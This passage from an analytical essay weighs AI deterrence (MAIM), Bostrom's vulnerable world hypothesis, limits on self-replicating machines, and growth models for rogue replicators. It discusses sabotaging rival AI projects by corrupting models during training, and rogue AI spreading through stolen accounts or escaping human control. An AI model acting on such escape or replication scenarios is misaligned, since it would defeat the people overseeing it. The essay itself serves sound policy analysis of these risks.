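*Multipolar AI is Underrated* also warns that an attempt to put one AI in charge of the world could provoke rivals into striking first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, see that threat as a possible source of stability. They expect states to sabotage any rival AI project that might lead to lasting dominance, and call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They discuss states racing to build superintelligence, chiefly the United States and China, rather than self-replication in general, but a state might see a rival's fast-growing replicators as the same kind of threat.

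A state that saw its rival start a dangerous AI project might first sabotage it in secret, for example by corrupting a model during training. If the project continued, the state could attack the data centres openly over the internet, then bomb them, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. A government that expects to lose its project this way has less reason to start it, and since each state can do this to the other, both hold back.

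Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM relies on acting before the rival succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the victim therefore doesn't need to know who sabotaged it. The expectation of sabotage is enough to discourage a project. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

For the threat to work, each state must know where its rival's advanced chips and data centres are and what they are doing. A data centre that runs chatbots for the public may look much like one where thousands of AIs are designing their successors. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the second activity, AI research with no human researchers, an intelligence recursion and treat it as a line that no state should cross. Each state must also believe that the other can see and damage its projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that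 states could deliberately increase both visibility and the ability to sabotage if there is too little of either.

At present, the data centres that rivals would target are hard to hide or protect. Hendrycks and Khoja describe them as worth billions of dollars and giving off so much heat that their owners can't easily put them underground. The supply of the best chips is also easy to interrupt. A rogue AI spread across thousands of stolen accounts, or a factory hidden on a distant asteroid, would not give rivals such an exposed target.

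### Where deterrence could fail

The threat of sabotage may be too weak to stop a determined state. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a state loses about as much by abandoning its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection.

Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 100 if it succeeds, and let *d* be the chance that the rival detects and stops it. The project is worth starting as long as

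100(1 − *d*) > 10,

so the rival must have at least a 90 percent chance of stopping it to deter it. If the rival also inflicts a punishment of 50 whenever it catches the project, a 60 percent chance is enough. The more doubtful the sabotage, the more punishment the threat has to include, and punishment is more likely to start a war.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that sabotage could be anywhere near that reliable. He notes in the institute's *Refining MAIM* that developers can restore an earlier saved version of a corrupted model. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably hit only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In the war games he has seen, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed progress but never halted it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns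 that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can help without stopping every project. They argue that protecting a project against attack takes resources away from research, and that a state that protects its project while refusing to negotiate shows its rivals what it intends. They want MAIM to last some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify more reliably. Even if they are right, MAIM is a way to get through the transition, so it gives little support to the claim that a balance could last for centuries.

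A state might also attack because it has misread the evidence. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that chips and data centres are a poor guide to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised officials and developers in the United States with its R1 model, which needed much less hardware because it used better algorithms. A similar surprise could let one state win before the other reacts. The United States could also make the opposite mistake, and take a Chinese stockpile of chips meant for ordinary cloud computing as a bid for dominance. Spying to prevent such errors could cause alarm too, since the same spies could steal what they find.

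False alarms may easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the rival is crossing the line, and a state's intelligence service detects 90 percent of real violations but also raises the alarm in 10 percent of innocent cases. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the violation is real is

0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) ≈ 32 percent.

Two out of three alarms are false. But in the earlier example of secret replication, a suspicion of only 12 percent was enough to make an attack worthwhile, so a rational state might attack in response to an alarm it knew was probably false.

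Inspections would reduce these errors, and *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis thinks this is circular. A state that can't tell when its rival has crossed the line can't credibly threaten to respond, so it has no leverage to get the inspections it would need to find out. It could threaten other targets instead, but that would be closer to blackmail.

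Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years, long enough for a rival to act. They also think deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how devastating it would have to be. This is a good reason to prefer managed deterrence to an unmanaged race, but managed deterrence could still fail.

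Other critics would rather make states less afraid of losing the race. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is sceptical of mutual sabotage altogether. As Hendrycks and Khoja report it, he and Oscar Delaney question whether the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since they are probably only months apart. If neither can, each has less reason to sabotage the other. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to deter conflict without halting its own progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience helps both sides if it protects them from attack, but under MAIM a state that hardens its data centres may look as if it is preparing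 to break the agreement.

Abecassis would keep the threat but apply it much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to see than a change in what an AI is doing, and a state could intervene before anyone had a dangerous system. This would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

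## The case for restricting replication before it spreads, and the case against

Some people would limit who may build replicators, starting while hardly anyone can, because they don't want to test whether a balance among replicating powers can last. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives the fullest argument for early limits of this kind, though it deals with dangerous technology in general.

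### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has moved far enough away from what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

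The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
2. No reliable mechanism solves global problems when states' vital interests are at stake.
3. People and states have widely varied motives. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

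Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made one by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government could close every physics department and confiscate glass and batteries, but somebody would leak or rediscover the method, and people would have hidden some of the materials. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be 8,000 such people in a world of eight billion.

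Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilisation with it. A technology that does more harm per use can be harder to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort produced a germ that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

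He considers several remedies. Giving up new technology would require people to stop inventing almost everywhere, which he regards as a catastrophe in itself. Changing people's motives would help surprisingly little, because nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to devastate civilisation with a new technology. Suppose the number could be anything from 1 to 10,000, and is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 1,000 and 10,000. If 10,000 such people exist, devastation is certain. Halving their number lowers the chance only to about 92 percent, because 5,000 would probably still be enough.

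Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, would require both preventive policing and global governance. The policing would have to be good enough to catch anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction, and the governance strong enough to make every state carry out that policing.

### Whether replication is a black ball

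A replicator is more like the germ than the bomb made of glass and metal. Each bomb destroys one city, so hundreds of people would each have to set one off to ruin civilisation. One working replicator might be enough, so the technology could be quite hard to use and still count as a Type-1 vulnerability.

People who release a self-replicating system may not want destruction. A state might release one because it fears a rival will do so first, and a mining company might lose control of its machines. Bostrom has a separate category, Type-2a, for technologies that give powerful actors an incentive to do enormous harm. Better domestic policing would not remedy these dangers, because the state that runs the police is also causing them. Some authority above the states would have to restrain it.

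A limit also needs to apply everywhere, because a single state or distant colony that doesn't enforce it could let replicators spread. Bostrom compares a state that refuses to police a catastrophic technology to a failed state that shelters pirates.

The argument carries over well up to this point, but a replicator may give more warning than either of Bostrom's examples. A nuclear explosion is over in an instant, so the police must act beforehand. A replicator starts small and has to grow, perhaps in full view, before it can threaten everyone. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability ends once people can afford to prevent unacceptable damage. If the incumbents can find and destroy a rogue replicator while it is small, replication is not a black ball, and something close to ordinary law enforcement may be enough. Otherwise, his case for preventing the first release is very strong.

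The surveillance might also be less intrusive than in Bostrom's best-known illustration, the "High-tech Panopticon". A replicator needs large computers or a factory, at least at first, so an authority might be able to watch data centres and mines instead of people's homes. In the Panopticon, everyone wears a necklace of cameras and microphones, AI reviews the recordings as they arrive, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. Bostrom calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than one percent of world output in total.

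### Why limits might have to come early

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to act if states waited until the danger was clear. Everybody knew about the risk of nuclear war throughout the Cold War. States could have reduced it and saved over ten trillion dollars by scrapping most of their weapons, but decades of effort led to only limited disarmament. A new surveillance system would also take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might spread within days of publication. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) similarly argues that AI companies can now change global security faster than governments can write rules.

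Another problem is that replication may increase the number of actors. Suppose a limit works only if everyone accepts it, and each actor has an independent 90 percent chance of doing so. The chance that all of them accept is 59 percent with five actors and half a percent with fifty. Negotiation is also easier while the actors are close together. Negotiators on Earth can exchange a hundred proposals in a week, but a single proposal and its answer take more than eight years between neighbouring stars.

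Real negotiations are less bleak than this calculation, because a strong coalition can put pressure on those who refuse. Five states had already tested nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. About fifty years later, Bostrom counted only nine nuclear powers, and no terrorist group was believed to have a bomb. So a limit can still achieve a lot after a technology has started to spread. It helped that bomb material is so hard to make and that bombs can't build more bombs. But a single replicator that escapes the treaty can supply its owner with as many more as the owner wants.

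### Is there a point of no return?

JordanStone thinks humanity is unusually powerful now because it could still ensure that no star system ever becomes stronger than the institutions governing all of them. That opportunity may be gone once independent settlers reach other stars, so JordanStone wants a long period of reflection before the first departure.

The deadline is less firm if later, faster ships can overtake the settlers, as JordanStone concedes they probably could. The first crew would probably not hurry on to a second star, so later crews would have time to invite them to accept common rules. JordanStone thinks they would probably agree.

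The faster the first settlers travel, the less time others have to launch a ship that can overtake them. Settlers travelling to a star ten light years away at one percent of the speed of light would take 1,000 years. A later ship at 10 percent of the speed of light would take 100 years, so it would arrive first if it left less than 900 years after them. But if the first ship travelled at half the speed of light, it would arrive in 20 years, and a pursuer at 90 percent of the speed of light would have to leave within about nine years to get there first.

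Self-replicating probes are harder to recall because there may soon be too many to chase. Suppose a slow probe takes 1,000 years to reach its star and another 500 to build two copies, which leave for new stars and do the same. After 15,000 years, 1,024 probes set out, each for a different star. A faster fleet could overtake them, but it would have to find every one, because a single survivor could start again. The makers could also send an order to stop by radio, which travels faster than any ship, but this would work only if every copy still received and followed it.

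Launching a slow ship with a human crew is probably not irreversible, but launching a fast self-replicating probe could be. In cases between these two, people lose control gradually and may need force to regain it. JordanStone suspects that any defensive advantage the settlers had would last only until civilisations learned to use the whole energy output of a star.

In *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), the philosopher Caleb Peppiatt argues that humanity should not start any effectively irreversible colonisation of space until someone has demonstrated robust safeguards against suffering. Peppiatt's examples of such steps are von Neumann probes, independent colonies able to expand further, and probes that carry microbes to seed life around distant stars. Peppiatt exempts settlement within the Solar System, on the grounds that people may be able to govern it more reliably.

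Peppiatt's main concern is suffering, not the balance of power. The book, written during an internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering, challenges the view that settling the stars would be very good because so many future beings might live there, since a vast number of them might suffer terribly. Even so, the proposed rule would cover the replicators that are hardest to recall, and it would still allow most of the industry that people might want in the near future. Deudney is more sceptical of expansion. According to Milligan (2024), Deudney's *Dark Skies* argues that humanity should give up many of its current ambitions in space.

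Peppiatt's line has two problems. A self-replicating industry in the Solar System would make interstellar probes much cheaper, so permitting it might put the forbidden step within everyone's reach. It is also hard to see how anyone could show that a safeguard will work for millions of years around stars nobody has visited. If the standard of proof is very strict, a rule meant to delay colonisation would in practice forbid it forever.

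### What the authority might do with its power

Whoever enforces a limit on replication could become more dangerous than the replicators. Bostrom concedes that better surveillance could help despots guard against rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. If fanatics or a special interest captured a world government, they might never permit the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

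A system used only in emergencies would still carry this risk. Bostrom quotes Sanchez (2013), who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the police may switch on only with a warrant. The police might respect that rule for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and a later government could use them against the population.

Replication makes this objection stronger. Every tyrant so far has depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. Bostrom notes that a centralised AI police force could suppress resistance without them. If that force could also copy itself, it would not need recruits. An authority might need self-copying machines to catch a fast-growing rogue replicator. A ban would then leave only that authority with replicators, which is the outcome a balance of power is supposed to prevent. JordanStone acknowledges that the kind of government needed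 to stop every galactic catastrophe has "very authoritarian vibes".

Bostrom replies that engineers could design the system so that several independent parties must agree before anyone can use it, and so that officials see only the information they need. He adds that if people build it carefully in quiet times, they may avoid a much worse one that a frightened government would put together after a disaster. He does not claim these points settle the matter, and says he is leaving aside most of the arguments against surveillance and world government.

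In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) takes the hypothesis seriously but suspects that there are ways to avoid catastrophe other than a surveillance regime. He is not sure that any benefit could justify living under one, but he asks whether somebody could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing people at least as much liberty as they have now. Existing surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or competition, which he finds encouraging because it suggests that there are many obvious improvements to try.

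Nielsen also notes that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, yet companies like it seem to have done relatively little harm. This is only weak evidence that mass surveillance can be safe. As he points out, Apple has no power of life and death over him, whereas an authority policing replicators would need to be able to use force. He is also uneasy about how much power such technical solutions give their designers.

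### War and lost benefits

Trying to limit replicators could start the war the limits are meant to prevent. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear powers. A similar cut-off date for replicators, announced in advance, would encourage every ambitious state to finish one before the deadline. A state that was falling behind might also see the ban as its rivals' attempt to make their lead permanent.

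Stronger policing within each state may not make war between states less likely. Bostrom thinks such policing might help states verify a treaty, but notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their populations. He considers it just as plausible that, without a reliable way to settle disputes, better control at home would make international conflict worse.

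A ban that everyone obeyed would also have drawbacks. Replicating machines might make energy and materials very cheap. In Ord's simple model, settling a second planet greatly reduces risk, and a civilisation that stayed on one planet to avoid these machines would miss that benefit. JordanStone doubts that this is a reason to hurry, because almost none of the likely disasters would leave Earth less habitable than Mars. That may change once settlements can support themselves.

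The loss from restricting replication depends mainly on how long the restriction lasts. If the stars remain usable for ten billion years, a delay of a thousand years gives up only one ten-millionth of that time. On this view, almost any improvement in safety would justify waiting. The people alive during the delay might disagree, since they would lose any cheap energy or medicine the machines could have provided. A permanent ban would give up everything replicators could have built.

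### A limit that gets harder to enforce

Criminals and reckless governments may ignore restrictions on replication. If nine out of ten powers stop working on replicators, the tenth, which is likely to be the least careful of them, will build the first one.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains why this could get worse with time. She is responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding the weights of the most capable models, and building safeguards into the models. Toner is open to all three measures, but not to the goal of keeping a capability out of the wrong hands indefinitely.

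Toner argues that the cost of building the best AI system keeps rising, so an authority can monitor the leading developers by tracking only a few enormous projects. But the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly once someone has reached it. She says that a task that needs one of the world's best computing clusters can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

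For example, suppose that training an AI able to copy itself and survive online costs $100 million today, and the cost falls by two-thirds every year. After five years it is about $400,000, and after ten it is about $1,700. An authority could start by inspecting a handful of companies, but would eventually have to inspect everyone who owns a good computer. Toner compares this to a world in which bombs need less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil make anyone with a large enough plot of land a suspect. The limit becomes both more invasive and less effective over time. Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz also reject the nuclear model in their opinion piece *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025).

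Toner calls the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its general spread an adaptation buffer, and she would use that time to prepare. To prepare for cyberattacks, for example, governments could help power companies and hospitals improve their security and plan how to recover. She supports modest restrictions that lengthen the buffer, such as keeping the newest models private for some months or years. But she warns that if AI advances very fast, the buffer may be too short to avoid a catastrophe.

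Toner's argument covers misuse by people and explicitly leaves out the danger that AI systems escape human control. It therefore applies to a criminal who copies a replicating AI, but not necessarily to an AI that spreads on its own initiative. She is less hopeful that people could adapt to machines more capable than themselves. It is also unclear whether the cost of physical replicators would fall in the same way. A design can spread as a file, but someone still has to make the first machine and launch it. An interstellar probe would need so much energy that for a long time only a few projects could attempt one. That makes it more like the enormous AI projects that Toner thinks an authority could track, though this would change if replicating factories made energy and rockets cheap.

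### Deciding before anyone understands the technology

Nobody has built a physical replicator that can make all its own parts, so anyone who writes rules for one today is largely guessing. David Collingridge, whom Bostrom cites, described this as a general dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but they don't yet know which changes it will need, and by the time they do, change has become slow and expensive.

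Nielsen points out that no ordinary experiment could test Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, because it concerns all possible future technologies. The danger of any one technology also depends on the others. Fire is far less of a threat in a city with fire engines and building codes. Similarly, a replicator that would ruin a defenceless civilisation might be only a nuisance to one with good sensors and weapons. Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that nobody is likely to discover anything that makes ruin nearly inevitable, even if society carries on as it is.

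However, our not knowing of a danger isn't evidence that we live in the friendly world. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and dunes of magnesium dust, each grain protected by a thin coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would have little reason to expect one. But magnesium burns in carbon dioxide, so once they understood enough chemistry, one of them might be able to set fire to the whole planet with a spark and a little oxygen. Nielsen has only roughly checked the chemistry, but his example shows how a civilisation could live for centuries beside a danger it had little reason to suspect.

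### Two ways to be wrong

Restricting replication unnecessarily will sacrifice its benefits and risk creating a tyranny, but restricting it too late may mean losing everything. Acting too late is the worse mistake if replicators are unstoppable, but that alone doesn't justify a restriction, because the restriction might not work.

Let *v* be the chance that unrestricted replication leads to disaster, and *e* the chance that a restriction would prevent that disaster. If the disaster would cost 100, a restriction is worthwhile when

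100 × *v* × *e* > its own cost.

Suppose the restriction gives up benefits worth 2 and carries a 5 percent chance of a permanent tyranny as bad as the disaster, for a total expected loss of 7. If the restriction would work half the time, it is worthwhile when *v* is above 14 percent. If it would work only one time in ten, *v* has to be above 70 percent. JordanStone's latest estimate for galactic dangers of all kinds was between 20 and 70 percent. Throughout that range, only the more reliable restriction is worth having. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous replicators are and still disagree about a ban, because only one of them thinks it could be enforced.

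Nobody can recall a million probes, so it may be safer to restrict replication first and relax the rules later, but only if the government is willing to relax them. Officials could always claim that a ban had prevented a disaster, because nothing would happen whether the ban had worked or had never been needed. Suppose a restriction comes up for renewal every 20 years, and each time there is a 5 percent chance that those in charge make it permanent. The chance that it has become permanent is 23 percent after a century and 92 percent after a thousand years.

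A pause of a few decades on interstellar replicators is therefore much easier to defend than an open-ended ban on replication, if people use the time to work out how to find and stop a rogue replicator.

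## How fast a replicator grows, and when a head start decides the outcome

The time available to find and stop a rogue replicator depends on how fast it grows and how fast everyone else grows. A population that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially. Ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand and twenty by about a million, so most of the growth comes at the end. If a replicator doubles every year and takes 50 years to use up the asteroid belt, it has used less than a thousandth of the belt after 40 years. Physical replicators grow more slowly than AI copies on rented computers, but they have far more room to grow.

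### How long a newcomer takes to catch up

Suppose a rogue replicator starts with mass *m* and doubles every *Tr* years, while an incumbent starts with mass *M* and doubles every *Ti* years. After *t* years the rogue's mass is *m* × 2^(*t*/*Tr*) and the incumbent's is *M* × 2^(*t*/*Ti*). Setting these equal and taking logarithms to base 2 gives the time the rogue needs to draw level:

*t* = log₂(*M*/*m*) / (1/*Tr* − 1/*Ti*).

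The numerator is how many doublings behind the rogue starts, and the denominator is how many doublings it gains on the incumbent each year. If the rogue grows no faster than the incumbent, it never catches up.

If a rogue factory has a mass of 100 tonnes and the incumbent industry has a mass of a billion tonnes, the incumbent is ten million times larger, a lead of about 23 doublings.

| Rogue doubles every | Incumbent doubles every | Time to draw level |
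|---|---|---|
| year | never (it stands still) | 23 years |
| year | 30 years, about the recent pace of economic growth | 24 years |
| year | 18 months | 70 years |
| year | year | never |
| 6 months | year | 23 years |

The rogue's starting size matters little, because a factory ten times as heavy would save it only about three doublings. The most important factor is whether the incumbent is growing at a similar speed.

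The 70-year case could not happen in the Solar System, because by then each side would weigh about 17 times as much as the Earth. The asteroid belt contains roughly 2.4 × 10^18 tonnes. If both sides draw on it, the incumbent, doubling every 18 months, could use it up in about 47 years. The rogue would then have only half a percent of the incumbent's mass, despite growing faster the whole time. But if the incumbent does not grow, the rogue needs only a billion tonnes to match it, which a single rocky asteroid about a kilometre across would supply.

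A small rogue can therefore catch up if the incumbents restrain their own growth. They can prevent this without growing all the time, as long as they can start soon enough. If the incumbent in the example waits ten years and then also doubles every year, it stays about 10,000 times larger than the rogue. If it waits 20 years, it is less than ten times larger.

### What brings exponential growth to an end

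Factories need power, and building a power supply takes energy, which limits how fast an economy can grow. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, examines this limit in the fourth part of a series called *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and supplies 10 megajoules a day, it produces the energy used to make it in ten days, and an economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than they can supply the energy to make more. Today's large solar installations take about a year to produce the energy used to build them. Much of their material is there to make them last for decades, and that material would be wasted in an economy that doubles every few months.

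Binder therefore sketches a panel more like the plastic sheeting that farmers spread over soil, built to last one year. The panel, with its batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, would generate the energy used to make them all in about ten days. After adding the energy needed to build the factories and the time materials spend in transit, he finds that the power supply could double every ten days to a month at best. This limit applies only to energy. Robots and computer chips have much longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they might hold growth back more.

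Binder's panels would also exhaust the known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, a few doublings of the world's power supply. Manufacturers could extract iodine from seawater, however, and might find a design without caesium. A reader of the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought advanced chips could easily be the bottleneck, because they are complicated to make and production takes a long time to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs, and that building extra capacity could make up for the delays, but he had not studied the question in detail.

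Delays matter more as growth gets faster. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a simple model in which new machines start work only after a delay *L*. If existing machines produce new ones at a rate *a*, the growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *a* × e^(−*gL*).

For example, suppose a population of machines would double every year if each machine started work as soon as it was built. If transport and construction delay that start by a year, the doubling time rises to about 19 months. Making the machines ten times as productive would then cut the doubling time to about five and a half months, compared with five weeks if there were no delay. A replicator that has to move parts between distant asteroids would therefore gain much less from better machines than one that finds everything in one place.

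The last limit on Earth is heat. A paper quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026) calculates that if energy use grew by 15 percent a year, the recent rate for AI infrastructure, civilisation would reach the planet's thermal limit in 67 years. At one doubling a year, the same growth would take about 14 years. According to the blog, people would find the Earth uninhabitable long before then. Solar panels add less heat than nuclear reactors because they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but the supply of sunlight is also limited. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now, which allows for fewer than 12 doublings.

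Space has room for about 30 more doublings. Carl Shulman, who studies the transition to advanced AI, told Rob Wiblin in an interview that the rest of the Solar System offers about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity to get rid of heat as the Earth does. A rogue can therefore also overtake an incumbent that doesn't expand into space. Suppose the billion-tonne incumbent doubles every year but stays on Earth, where it has to stop at 3,000 times its original size. A 100-tonne rogue in space that also doubles every year would overtake it after 35 years. If the incumbent had expanded into space as well, it would still be ten million times larger than the rogue.

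### Estimates of the doubling time

Engineers have made such estimates in design studies for decades. The 1980 NASA summer study proposed a 100-tonne seed factory that would land on the Moon and build a copy of itself within a year, while still importing a few parts such as electronics. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Metzger and colleagues, 2013) proposed starting with cruder machines that rely on shipments from Earth, with each generation making more of its own parts. In its model, landing 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years is enough to establish a self-sustaining industry. With 41 tonnes, the industry could grow to as much as 40,000 tonnes.

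More recent estimates start from factories on Earth. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect three stages of growth once AI can do all the thinking involved in physical production. First, AI tells human workers what to do, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots take over the manual work, and the system of robots and factories copies itself about once a year. Finally, very small machines, or nanotechnology, might double in number in days or weeks.

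The yearly figure comes from rough comparisons. American manufacturers produce goods worth about half of their physical capital each year, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think that better management by AI could shorten this by a factor of two to four. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) instead calculates that a humanoid robot costing $100,000 would pay for itself in less than six months if it could work as well as a person. The number of robots might grow even faster at first, because such returns would attract investment from outside the industry.

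For the last stage, Davidson and Hadshar use animals as a comparison. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so complicated things can copy themselves that fast. But a fruit fly doesn't have to make steel or computer chips, and it lives on food that other organisms have already made. Some readers thought the estimate was too slow, since evolution may not have found the fastest possible design. Others thought it was too fast, because today's solar panels take so long to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Binder's ten-day panel partly answers the second objection, but it hasn't been built.

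Binder (2026) also arrives at about a year in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, using much more detailed data. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. The American government publishes tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Binder replaces the workers in these tables with robots and computers, assumes that industry reinvests everything it makes, and calculates how fast all the industries together could expand. Von Neumann also worked out the mathematics for this calculation.

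In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder allows for poorer ores, a switch away from fossil fuels, and construction time. The economy would then double every 1.2 years if factories ran around the clock with normal stoppages, and every nine months if they never stopped. If people consumed part of the output, these doubling times would rise to about 2.2 and 1.2 years.

These calculations use production methods from 2017. Binder later estimates four to eight months if industry changes its methods but invents nothing new. For example, it could leave out offices and driver's cabs, which robots don't need, and use machines that wear out quickly but are cheaper to build. Some of the best methods are old ones that used more workers and fewer machines to make the same goods. Because it worked this way, the American economy of 1947 could have copied itself more than twice as fast as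 today's if its labour had been free. If robots make labour cheap again, steel mills like those of 1947 become good value.

These speeds are all for an economy that has already reorganised to make more factories. Today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after AGI arrives, and another two to double again. An incumbent that has held back can't assume it will be able to grow at full speed as soon as it sees a rival doing so.

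### Why growth may be slower

Robots do not yet build robots without people, so current production figures are little guide to how fast a replicator would grow or when a head start would decide the outcome. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with production doubling every six months, and 570,000 robotic arms, with production doubling every eight years. Humanoid production is growing from almost nothing and relies on outside investment. In the most comparable historical cases, such as mobilisation for the Second World War, sudden demand raised the growth rate of production by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2.

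Many economists expect a much smaller effect from AI. Jones and Tonetti argue that the tasks machines can't do well will hold back everything else. In their model, faster growth from automation leaves output only 4 percent higher by 2040, and 19 percent higher by 2060, than it would otherwise be. They call the paper very preliminary. They got their estimate of how fast automation proceeds by asking ChatGPT, and they plan to improve it.

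Binder replies that a few tasks robots cannot yet do need not limit growth for long. If people still have to do one task in 20, workers whom robots have replaced elsewhere can do it, so production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This works only if most people can learn the remaining tasks. The argument is much weaker if those tasks require, say, a few thousand specialists in chip-making machinery.

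*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, criticises forecasts that assume output rises in proportion to capital, so that each extra machine is as useful as the last. Binder's tables have a similar weakness. They list the inputs needed to make steel today, and he assumes that making a hundred times as much steel would take a hundred times as much of each input, except where he adjusts for depletion. He has tested some of the likely exceptions, but nobody has data on an economy of that size.

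Another objection is that people might not want so many goods. One reader asked Binder who would be "buying a car every other day". Limited consumer demand is less of an obstacle for a balance of power, because a state that fears its neighbours can always use more weapons and more factories to make them. Vasco Grilo made a fairer criticism when he reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder. He thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible, but has shown very little about how likely it is.

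If production doubles every year, a state that starts two years before its rival has four times the production, so even a short pause could leave a state far behind. Reinvesting more has a similar effect. Binder compares two countries of equal size, both able to grow at a rate of 0.8 a year if they reinvest everything. If one does so and the other reinvests only half, the first is about twice as large after two years. Shulman points out that a small country, such as the United Arab Emirates, could also gain enormously by permitting construction that larger ones forbid. A restriction that only the largest powers obey might therefore create new rivals.

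### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In the catch-up formula, two powers with the same doubling time keep the same relative size. But in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson argues that after AGI, a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce still more output, and that the doubling time would shrink as the economy grew. A large economy would then grow faster than a small one using the same technology, so its lead would widen. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect such an acceleration.

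He illustrates it with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start and *k* is the same for everyone. Suppose one country starts with an output of 60 and the rest of the world with 40. By the time the leader has doubled to 120, the others have reached 60. When the leader reaches 600, they have 100, and when it reaches 6,000, they have only about 118. Its share has risen from 60 to 98 percent although it has not attacked anyone. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only the period before physical limits take over.

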